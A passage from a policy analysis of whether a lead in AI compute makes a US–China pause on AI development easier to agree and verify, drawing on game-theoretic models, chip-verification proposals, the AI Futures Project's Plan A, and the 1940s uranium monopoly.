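Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Gan finds cooperation supportable only until month 18.9, well short of the five years in the AI Futures Project's plan. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The date falls to month 10.9 if either the leader needs two months to restart its programme or compute doubles every three months instead of six. If the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader and inspectors verify this, the pause becomes safer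 and more valuable, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

In Gan's equations, the window stops shrinking if the follower's compute stops growing. A treaty that froze the stock of chips as well as the training of models would therefore remove the main cause of the deadline. The states that control chip production could deliver such a freeze, though the follower would surely insist that it apply to the leader too.

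### A follower with more compute

When the follower has more compute, it relies less on the leader and the window is shorter from the start. Gan keeps the lag at six months and shifts the follower's progress from diffusion to its own research. When 41% of its progress comes from diffusion instead of 81%, the follower catches up in 7.6 months, and the last supportable date is month 2.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. That agreement never starts at the assumed cost, though it could at half that cost.

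A lead in compute can partly replace a lead in models. Without diffusion, an agreement with a follower that has the same compute can start only if the follower is at least 11.6 months behind. If the follower has a quarter of the leader's compute, a lag of 4.9 months is enough. If the two countries have equal models and equal compute, a breakout puts the cheater ahead at once, and cooperation depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. They can cooperate until month 12.4 if the decisive lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, but cannot cooperate at all if it is six months.

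China is probably closer to Gan's less favourable cases than the main example suggests. In that example, the follower does its own research at 13% of the leader's pace, which would require less than 2% of the leader's compute. China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States. If Chinese developers used it as productively as American ones, Gan's formula would put their own research at about 37% of the leader's pace. That is between two of Gan's cases, whose last supportable dates are month 8 and month 2.5. The comparison is rough, because the national totals include chips that serve customers, and the pause in the scenario would not begin until 2035.

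### When the leader expects to win more

So far the leader's compute has only given it more time. But a state with more chips would also expect to win more from a race, which makes an agreement harder. In the main example, each country expects half of the control. If the leader instead expects 55%, the last date at which an agreement is supportable moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and if it expects 60%, to month 2.9.

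The problem comes from the follower, because Gan assumes that an agreement divides control in the same proportions as a race would. A follower that expects 40% of control gains 1.38 from the agreement instead of 1.5, so it will give up less for monitoring. It also has less to lose if its rival catches it cheating, and it would gain 2.44 over the race from a successful breakout, instead of 2.2. The effect also runs in the other direction, and cooperation lasts until month 25.7 if the leader expects only 45%.

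Gan reports the two effects of an advantage separately and does not link a wider lead to a larger share of control, but the equations show roughly how they trade off. Halving the follower's compute at the start of the pause would delay the last supportable date by six months, the time compute takes to double. A rise of less than four percentage points in the leader's expected share would cancel this gain. So if governments believe that chips largely determine who wins, a bigger chip advantage makes this agreement harder to sustain.

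Paying the follower for complying to the end might solve the problem, although the leader in the game can propose only a level of monitoring. With a 60% share, the leader gains 1.62 from the agreement. If it gave 0.4 of this to the follower, Gan's formulas would put the last supportable date back at about month 18. This extension is not in Gan's paper, and it works only if the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. The payment also gives the leader more reason to cheat, since it makes the agreement less attractive to the leader.

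Gan calculates how long the leader has to respond to the follower, but assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond to the leader. If the follower's response time also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation in the main example ends at month 12.4. The model is therefore less informative about the follower's security, which is what the state without the chips would worry about most.

The payoffs are also assumed, and Gan states that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. The dates show the direction and relative strength of each factor's effect within the example, but they do not predict how long a real treaty would last. Being overtaken during a pause might not be a disaster. In Gan's calibration, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. A breakout is decisive only if the follower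 can use its temporary lead to do something irreversible.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a proxy for limits on its hardware, lengthens it to 13.3 months. This suggests that a leader should guard its research. Stafford and Trager consider the opposite policy in *The IAEA Solution*, whose title recalls the nuclear bargain in which states receive civilian assistance in return for restraint. In their model, a follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it.

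A follower that agrees to stop racing in exchange for cash has to trust the leader to keep paying. After some years without racing, the follower may have fallen too far behind to credibly threaten to start again, and the leader could then stop the payments. If the leader shares technology instead, the follower remains able to resume the race. The leader knows this, so it has a reason to keep sharing, which makes the agreement self-enforcing. Stafford and Trager also find that neither side needs perfect monitoring.

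When the rewards of being first are high, the bargain between leader and follower works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. This is probably because the leader must have a reason to bargain and be able to accept the follower's terms. A follower just behind the leader has a good chance of winning, so it would demand a great deal, and what the leader shared might put it ahead. A follower far behind poses little threat, so the leader would do better to keep its discoveries to itself. An advantage in compute could therefore widen a small gap enough to make a bargain possible, or widen a larger one so much that the leader no longer has reason to bargain.

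The form of compensation matters for AI in the same way. Chips that the follower owns would help it resume racing if the leader broke its word. Access to a model over the internet is more like cash, because the leader can end it at any time. A follower should therefore trust the bargain more if it receives chips, and value them above the same computing power rented from the leader's companies. But chips would also speed up a breakout by the follower, which in Gan's model shortens the leader's response window, so the leader would trust the bargain less.

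### Whether each side wants to race

Gan assumes that without monitoring each country would advance whatever the other did. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) examine when this is true in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thought on most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two identical countries each choose between a cautious pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI receives A and the second receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the greater danger.

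When both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. A cautious country facing an accelerating one has a lower chance, x. Acceleration is the better choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the value of the extra chance of winning. If, hypothetically, A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 24. If c is 15, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. If c is 30, each country prefers caution as long as the other is cautious, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Both may still end up racing, because once one accelerates, the other suffers c either way and does better by accelerating too.

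Verification does a different job in each case. In the coordination game it only has to reassure each side that the other is being cautious. In the prisoner's dilemma a country would cheat even if it felt reassured, so cooperation needs some future punishment, and punishment needs detection. Abraham and colleagues add that AGI may take many rounds to arrive and that development earns money in the meantime. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. If both countries choose a pace and stick to it, mutual caution is stable when

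[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

C is what a country earns per round when both are cautious, and F is what it earns if it alone accelerates. With the cost of 15 and 10% chance of AGI per round used above, a country has to earn at least 1 more per round from mutual caution than from accelerating alone. That seems unlikely if faster development also brings in more customers. If AGI were closer, this difference would have to be larger.

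The RAND model treats the two countries as identical, so it does not directly show the effect of an advantage. Abraham and colleagues list unequal payoffs as a possible extension, and unequal chances of winning are also easy to add. Suppose the leader would have an 80% chance of coming first if both states were cautious. Accelerating alone might raise the leader's chance to 90%, or the follower's from 20% to 45%. With the same prizes, acceleration is worth 8 to the leader and 20 to the follower. If the cost is 15, only the follower gains by accelerating alone. The leader expects it to do so, and therefore accelerates too. In this example, the advantage makes only the leader willing to accept a limit.

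Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States and China are not in a prisoner's dilemma. They start from the assumptions of those who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. On those assumptions, they argue, racing risks an attack by a rival that fears defeat, loss of control over the system, and the concentration of power within the winning country. A state that cared most about survival would therefore prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected others to.

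In RAND's terms, this amounts to saying that c is large. It would not persuade a government that thinks the dangers are small or that it can manage them. Katzke and Futerman also expect verification to be manageable because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That is doubtful while companies train frontier models and serve ordinary customers on the same chips.

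Their argument about war implies that a wide lead in compute could make the race more dangerous for the leading state. A rival that thinks it might win has reason to keep racing, but one that is sure to lose might attack the leader's data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. This might make the leader readier to accept a limit, provided that it took the threat of attack seriously.

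### Uncertainty about capabilities

Governments do not know exactly how far ahead or behind they are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines how this uncertainty affects the safety of a race. In the model, two states each have a research capability and choose how much to spend on safety. A state's performance falls by the amount it spends. If the winner has neglected safety, its technology may cause a disaster that harms both states equally.

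The better performer is more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness. The first state's chance of winning is

e^(dk₁) / (e^(dk₁) + e^(dk₂))

where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' performance and d is the decisiveness of the race. Suppose that the first state leads by 0.5. If d is 2, it wins 73% of the time. If d is 10, it wins 99% of the time. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then buys a large gain in the chance of winning.

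When capabilities are public, states that discover a wide gap compete less, because the leader can be cautious without losing its lead and the follower has little hope of catching up. But states that discover they are close cut safety sharply to get ahead. The first effect is stronger except in highly decisive races, so openness usually reduces the risk compared with a race in which each state knows only its own capability. Overestimating a rival can also be dangerous. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

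Sales records and satellite images give some idea of how many chips a country has, so compute makes capabilities partly public. If this evidence shows a wide gap, this model predicts a safer race, but a safer race also gives both states less to gain from an agreement. If inspections revealed that the two states were nearly level and the agreement later collapsed, the race that followed could be more dangerous than the one the agreement had prevented, at least where a small lead decided the outcome.

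The model contains no treaty, so it is relevant to restraint only in describing what each state can expect without one. In the model, the race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser's conduct affects safety relative to the winner's, so a leader cannot ignore a follower that is losing. A follower with few chips could still cause a disaster through careless development, and a limit that bound only the leader would not reduce that risk.

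### Terms of exit

A state's willingness to sign depends partly on how the limit ends. Finke compares rules for relaxing a cap on training compute. A good rule should track whether the danger has fallen, leave governments some freedom to change their minds, be easy to check and have worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict. A fixed expiry date is simple to verify but ignores the danger, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race. A rule based on progress in safety research would track the danger more closely, but the parties might disagree about whether they had met it.

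Finke argues that a larger gap in capabilities allows more accuracy at the expense of verifiability and precedent. This assumes that the leader mainly wants to reduce the risks of AI and, with a comfortable lead, can wait for a condition that is harder to judge. A follower might suspect a different motive, because a leader that earns rents from being ahead could use a vague condition to keep the follower in second place by insisting that AI is still unsafe. The state that lacks compute therefore has good reason to prefer a fixed date.

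The proposed compromise is a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would draw up conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the time taken by the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date. This clause is mainly meant for cases where a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up.

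Even after two years of a pause, Gan's follower needs longer than the four months' notice to catch up, so a leader that began preparing on the day of the notice would probably keep its lead. But notice does not protect against a secret breakout. Finke assumes that signatories cannot shut down each other's chips and that they comply mainly out of fear for their reputations. Five years is a long time to rely on that fear if data centres keep growing and the time available to respond keeps shrinking.

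### Which assumptions decide whether an advantage helps

Gan's results imply that a compute advantage helps an agreement if it allows more time to respond to cheating, but hurts it if it raises the leader's expected winnings. More chips would normally do both, so the net effect depends on how far governments think compute determines the outcome. If Chinese leaders expect better algorithms or faster adoption to make up for fewer chips, their expected share stays near a half and the American lead mostly adds response time. If they agree with Washington that chips are decisive, they expect little from an agreement that preserves the current balance and have more reason to cheat on it.

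Gan's model fixes the terms of the agreement, which makes the second effect look stronger than it has to be. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader can offer technology in exchange for restraint, and a moderate gap helps the two sides reach agreement. Whether real governments could adjust the terms this way depends partly on domestic politics, since an American administration would have to defend sending technology to its main rival.

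The effect of a gap between leader and follower also depends on how hostile the follower is. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a moderately hostile follower will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so a wide gap keeps it cautious even without a treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarizing related work by Stafford, report that a wider gap instead increases risk when hostility is high. A follower that regards defeat as nearly as bad as disaster has little reason to be careful, and the further behind it is, the more risk it must take to have any chance of winning.

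The models also differ on which state is the obstacle to an agreement. It is the follower in Gan's example with unequal shares and in the unequal version of the RAND model. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that is too far ahead may not want to bargain. None of these papers measures what either government expects from a race, even though in Gan's example a difference of ten percentage points in that expectation determines whether an agreement lasts a year and a half or three months.

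## Verification: does control of chips make limits easier to accept?

Gan's agreement works only if monitoring is likely enough to expose a secret programme within months, at a price both states would pay. Inspectors' ability to do this depends on what they can learn from chips, buildings and power meters, and on who controls their instruments.

### What inspectors can learn

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise inspectors to track chips instead of searching for secret data centres. A developer could spread a training run over many small, hard-to-find sites, but only a few companies make the chips. Inspectors would start from factory output or each state's declarations, count the chips in each data centre, and install cameras to make sure none leave. These steps need no new technology, but states would have to admit foreign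 inspectors.

Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. The chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Anyone who extracts the key can answer in the chip's place and make a smuggled chip appear to be where it should be. If the key stays safe, the host state reveals only a rough location and does not have to admit visitors.

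Export controls make verification easier because they concentrate AI compute in a few countries and so, as Scher and Thiergart note, reduce the number of governments that have to take part. But Scher and Thiergart suggest that strict export controls and strong security for American models might also make an international agreement unnecessary for a time, because the US government could then control frontier development through domestic rules. A US government that believed this would have less reason to agree to a limit, even though the limit would be easier to verify.

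Satellites can monitor the largest sites without anyone's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company announcements with images of Khazna's data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The announcements did not always match the actual construction. A site's electricity use also puts an upper limit on how many chips can be running there. Ten thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 14 megawatts, which would be noticeable at a small site but not in a fleet that draws more than a gigawatt.

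None of this shows what the chips are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that one state cannot reliably learn what another's chips are computing without its cooperation. Patterns in power use give some clues, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that these would be enough against a government trying to disguise its activities, unless inspectors could briefly see the code and learn which pattern each kind of job produces.

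A cooperating data centre could keep a register of everything its chips did. Inspectors would re-run a sample of the listed jobs, check the results, and add up the unexplained chip-hours. If there were too few for a banned training run, the operator would have shown that it complied. Inspectors would have to re-run the jobs on computers that both states trust not to leak the code, and the states would first have to build those computers.

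Another option is to make large training runs impractical by slowing the connections between groups of chips. During training, chips constantly exchange gradients, the corrections to a model's parameters, which contain far more data than the text a finished model sends to its users. Scher and Thiergart suggest joining chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still run a finished model but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the wiring, but they would not need access to the code.

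Verifiers might also copy the traffic between machines. Cankaya lists unsolved engineering problems with this approach in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Splitting an optical signal weakens it, so the copy may need to be amplified, and manufacturers would have to produce taps that can handle the volume of data. Cankaya wants pilot projects, beginning with a demonstration that engineers can convert an existing data centre to run only inference.

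Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would place a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could compare snapshots of the chip's memory with the declared job and control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also expect older methods, such as staff interviews and whistleblower protection, to help a good deal.

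### Readiness and cost

Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of these methods need years of research, but they think states could verify many agreements soon if governments wanted to, because wider access for inspectors can often replace missing technology. Harack and colleagues judge what states could verify now and after five years of serious effort, using more pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers will be able to train models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms will quickly make each chip more useful, and that a treaty might have to cover secret military and intelligence work without exposing it.

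| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
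| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A leader that wants to trade chips for restraint could ship the chips today, but years might pass before it could check a promise about what the follower's data centres compute. Shipping the chips in instalments would reduce the leader's risk, though early shipments would still depend on trust. Given these delays, the Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now.

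Cost estimates are rough. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the initial hardware in the single-digit billions and says it would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that a more elaborate system with duplicate security parts would be bearable even if it raised overhead from 5% to 10%. Gan's results depend heavily on the cost of monitoring, but Gan measures it in abstract units that can't be converted to dollars. Governments may care more about the secrets that inspectors could learn, which neither estimate includes.

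### Plan A's monitored pause

Gan took the model's scenario from Plan A, the central proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which came out in July 2026. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation and puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5% to 20%.

In the first stage, the United States and China declare where their AI chips are, and the whole world stops training new models. *A short summary of AI 2040* says governments would probably verify the halt by checking that data centres were doing only inference. Customers could therefore keep using existing models while the two governments negotiated permanent rules.

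Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the plan's text, describes in *Introducing Plan A* how the permanent system would work. The governments would order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers. Most existing chips are in giant data centres, which are hard to hide because each can use as much electricity as a power plant produces. The governments would trace the rest through customer records. Nearly all the chips would then move to licensed sites where the other side's auditors could install monitoring equipment, and auditors in the factories would make sure new chips went there too. Training would resume under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries would raise together. Frontier companies would publish their training methods but keep their models' weights secret.

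Dutch and Japanese resistance to American export rules suggests that controlling the supply of AI chips would be harder than Alexander claims. Alexander calls it easy because the few companies that can design or make the chips are in the United States, China or countries that depend on those two. Alexander also expects the monitoring technology to be ready in one to two years, which is optimistic given Harack and colleagues' estimate and Cankaya's list of open problems.

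The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, gives a median estimate that a competent secret project in China could divert 0.5% of the world's compute. These figures are hard to reconcile if the 98.5% applies to each country separately, as Alexander implies. If China still had about a tenth of the world's compute, 0.5% of the world total would be 5% of China's own, which is more than the 1.5% left untraced.

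The same author estimates about a 20% chance that a secret project overtakes the agreement, or forces the parties to abandon it, in the first ten years. A co-author estimates about a 50% chance that the agreement breaks down or seriously degrades in that time. These are personal judgments, but they suggest that better detection would remove only part of the risk.

Compute would keep growing under the agreement, so if it broke down, the race that followed could be faster than the one it had stopped. Plan A would therefore put America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each owner would destroy its chips before the rival could seize them, and both would be left with agreed reserves in proportion to their strength before the deal. This would preserve the leader's advantage, which should make the arrangement easier for the United States to accept and harder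 for China.

*AI 2040* argues that China would sign a treaty because it is losing. In the plan's 2029 scenario, China is behind in both models and compute, and its smaller stock of compute will widen the gap in models. *A short summary of AI 2040* adds that a treaty would be harder to reach if the United States lost its lead. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that a shared fear of AI does not settle who keeps the lead, who inspects sites linked to the military, or how states divide the gains. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* similarly objects that the plan explains at length how to make compute visible to governments but includes no procedure for making decisions. The plan also assumes that the United States makes only good choices, so it cannot show whether the United States would sign while in the lead.

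### Why a large fleet is harder to check

The following calculation comes from none of these works. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose that a state hides 10,000 of them and runs them at 40% of capacity for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Together they perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that it took about 25,000 chips, but they were an older type, about a third as fast as the H100.

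Suppose inspectors want to rule out a run that would take 10,000 chips 100 days. A 1% error in counting a fleet of one million chips could hide all 10,000. In a fleet of 100,000, the same error would hide only 1,000 chips, which would need 1,000 days to do the same work. Inspectors therefore have to account for 99% of the larger fleet but only 90% of the smaller one.

The state with the most compute may be the hardest to verify. Suppose the United States has 72% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide and China has 10%. To rule out 10,000 hidden chips in either country, inspectors would have to account for 99.92% of American compute or 99.4% of Chinese compute. The same percentage error would also worry China more, because 1% of American compute equals about 7% of China's total, while 1% of Chinese compute equals 0.14% of the American total.

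At present, though, the percentage errors are far from equal. Epoch AI estimates that China has between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of smuggled compute, a range wider than a tenth of the whole American fleet. China's chips are probably harder to count than America's today because so many of them arrived secretly. The American fleet would become harder to count only after China had declared its smuggled chips and inspectors had confirmed the number.

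The precision inspectors need also depends on what the agreement bans. A model like GPT-4 is no longer near the frontier. If only training runs a hundred times larger than GPT-4's were dangerous, a cheater would need a million H100s for 100 days, and a 1% error would be harmless even in the American fleet. A strict limit on small runs would therefore require much closer inspection of the leader than a loose limit that covers only the largest runs.

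### Telling permitted work from banned work

Chips that inspectors have counted may still be used for banned work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why states manage to limit some technologies with both military and civilian uses but not others. It considers two features of a technology. The first is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If they look alike, inspectors need more intrusive access to find a violation. The second is how deeply the technology is embedded in a country's armed forces and economy. If it is embedded everywhere, inspectors will also see unrelated military and commercial secrets. The paper argues that agreement is hardest when both problems occur together, because the inspections needed to find violations would also expose the most secrets. It tests this argument on data about modern weapons technologies.

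Limits on data centres are hard to verify because a building where engineers train a model to plan cyberattacks looks much like one that runs a chatbot. The operator can also switch between the two jobs without moving a chip. Inspections could expose customers' records and the weights of valuable models, which are held on the same machines. The leader has more data centres and more business running through them, so it would probably expose more to inspectors than the follower would. Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and are not aiming for AGI. If they succeed, China's data centres will be just as embedded in its economy, and the difference in exposure may shrink.

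A cap on all large training runs would cover both military and civilian AI, so inspectors would not need to separate the two. They would only have to tell large training runs from other work, and if the connections between groups of chips were slow, they could see that difference in the wiring. The cap would give up some civilian benefits, but it would need less intrusive inspection than a ban on military AI.

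It is harder to separate the chips from everything else a state wants to hide. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible. Armed forces will still want their own chips, and a leading state that exempted its military sites from verification would be asking the follower to trust it where a secret advance would be most dangerous.

### Checks built into the chips

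A supplier can reduce the need for on-site inspections by selling chips that report their location or block banned computations. The buyer may see these features as surveillance, or as a way for a rival to shut down its computers.

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. About two weeks earlier, Nvidia had announced that Washington would let it resume selling the chip. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and claimed that American experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. It asked Nvidia to explain any backdoors, or hidden means of access, and to supply documents. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.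 A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers and hostile governments.

The regulator offered no technical proof when it announced the summons, and Beijing had another motive, which was to get Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Nvidia, in turn, wanted to keep its Chinese customers. But Beijing had some reason for suspicion. Two weeks later, Nusca (2025), in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments to see if they ended up in China*, reported that American authorities had hidden trackers in chip shipments. The trackers were not part of the chips' design, so they do not contradict Nvidia's denial. Reber's argument applies mainly to controls that someone can operate from outside. A chip that could only report its location would carry less risk, but a buyer would need a way to confirm that it could do nothing else.

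Aarne and Petrie propose several checks that neither side would control. States could examine an existing design together, or develop a new one jointly and justify every choice to each other. For the physical enclosure, Aarne and Petrie prefer a new design, because engineers have fewer reliable ways to prove that an existing one is secure. As a reason for caution, they cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

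If two blocs didn't trust each other enough to design a security processor together, each could make its own to the same specification. Every instruction would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. Other countries could also trust the device, provided the blocs did not conspire. The mechanism that compares the outputs would still need protection that both blocs trusted, perhaps one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

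Each bloc could instead build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a strong incentive to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this arrangement to the security processor, because a deliberate flaw might let its maker restrict the other bloc's chips. A Chinese buyer of American chips with built-in controls would face the same risk.

Factories would also need supervision. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every 1,000 finished devices, which would give a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. The same formula gives a more than 99.9% chance of detecting the 10,000 in the example above. But a single compromised device would almost certainly go undetected, and one might be enough to steal a powerful model.

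Joint checks would have to cover the leader's own chips, and the leader could no longer supply chips with controls that only it could operate. Those restrictions on the leader may be why joint checks would appeal to a follower.

People outside government also fear surveillance. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that comparisons with a global panopticon were among the most common objections to Plan A, and argues that Silicon Valley tends to mistake ordinary regulation for dictatorship. Aarne and Petrie think the rules could probably exempt consumer graphics chips. That exemption should reassure people with gaming computers, but it would not reassure a government worried about its data centres.

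### Chips and methods that escape the count

American sales records do not cover chips that China makes for itself. According to Chan, China is developing every layer of AI, from chips to applications. Huawei's expected output for 2026, 880,000 H100-equivalents, is small compared with Nvidia's but 88 times the size of the hidden cluster in the example. Inspectors would have to enter Chinese factories to count these chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could secretly make chips without security hardware or stockpile older ones. They propose an international register of factories, chips and data centres, and expect intelligence agencies to look for anything missing from it.

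Export controls affect verification by keeping advanced chip production in a few hands for now, but also by giving China more reason to build factories that American officials cannot monitor. As China's own production grows, the United States will depend more on China's permission to inspect.

More efficient training makes compute a weaker measure of a model's ability, even if inspectors count every chip correctly. Suppose the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After a little over two years, 1,000 chips could do in 100 days what once took 10,000. A 1% error in counting the fleet of 100,000 chips would then be enough to hide a dangerous run. Alexander expects agreements that don't rely on trust to become impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, which could happen within a few decades.

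In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one critic argued that a far more efficient algorithm would make any limit on large clusters ineffective, and called for restrictions on publishing AI research. Another participant replied, without giving evidence for the figure, that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute. If so, a cap on compute would also slow the search for better algorithms, and counting chips would stay useful for verification for longer.

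The AI Futures Project would slow the development of new algorithms and let most progress come from additional chips, because governments can guard chips more easily than ideas. Inspectors would then have more chips to count, and if the leader keeps its share, most of the additional chips will be in its own data centres.

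## Historical cases: limits on an input that one side held

No government has signed anything like Plan A, so evidence on how real states behave has to come from older technologies. In 1945 the United States and Britain controlled nearly all the uranium being mined. In 1921 the United States had the shipyards and the money to outbuild every other navy. Since the 1950s a few states have held most of the world's bomb material and most of the data from nuclear tests. In each case governments discussed a limit, and the record shows who proposed it, who refused, and how long the advantage seemed likely to last.

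### The uranium monopoly

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He wanted enough uranium for his own factories and as little as possible for anyone else's. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up a trust to buy mineral rights around the world. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), Groves's staff went through tens of thousands of documents and gathered information on more than fifty countries. In 1945 the Belgian government gave the trust exclusive rights to the output of Shinkolobwe, a mine in the Congo.

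On 3 December 1945, Groves reported the results to the Secretary of War in a memorandum, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*. It sorts the world's uranium by how soon and how cheaply anyone could mine it.

| Kind of uranium | Trust countries | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
| Large lower-grade deposits that companies could soon develop | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
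| Large low-grade deposits, ten years or more ahead, if cost did not matter | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Russia and Argentina) |

Later accounts apply the 97% figure more broadly than Groves did. He applied it only to current output, while Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, applies it to all the world's known uranium, and the museum applies it to all uranium ore. Groves also wrote that complete control was impossible. He thought the Soviet Union probably could not use its own deposits "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", but Stalin did disregard them.

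*The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days* (Ichikawa, 2021) describes how the Soviet Union surveyed its whole territory for uranium and demanded "cooperation" from the new pro-Soviet governments of Eastern Europe. Most of the early ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. By 1948 Soviet mines were producing enough to sustain industrial-scale enrichment. Gordin counts the uranium shortage among the things that most slowed the Soviet project, so the monopoly still gained the United States some time. How much is unclear, because the Soviet Union was also rebuilding its heavy industry after the war.

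American guesses about when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb ranged from two years to never. Groves said seven to ten years in September 1945, five to 20 in October and 15 to 20 in November. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said five years from 1946. An intelligence estimate from October 1946, quoted in a history published by the CIA, gave a date between 1950 and 1953. According to a study from the US Air Force Academy, the original policy of containment assumed that a usable Soviet weapon was about a decade away. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

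Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets generally predicted a longer American atomic monopoly. Groves knew how little uranium ore the trust had left for other countries, and physicists who didn't know this came closer to predicting the date of the first Soviet test. Control of the ore may therefore have made the United States complacent, although Gordin puts more weight on Groves's low opinion of Soviet industry.

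### An offer to give it up

Some officials wanted to use the advantage before it disappeared. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (September 1945), Stimson asked how long the United States could safely enjoy its "momentary superiority". He expected a Soviet bomb in four to 20 years and thought the date mattered less than whether the Soviet Union would by then be a willing partner.

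Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that Stimson had earlier hoped to trade atomic information for political liberalisation in the Soviet Union. They also report that James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, turned to cooperation after he realised that the bomb was not helping him in talks with Moscow. So the monopoly was a weaker bargaining tool than US officials had expected.

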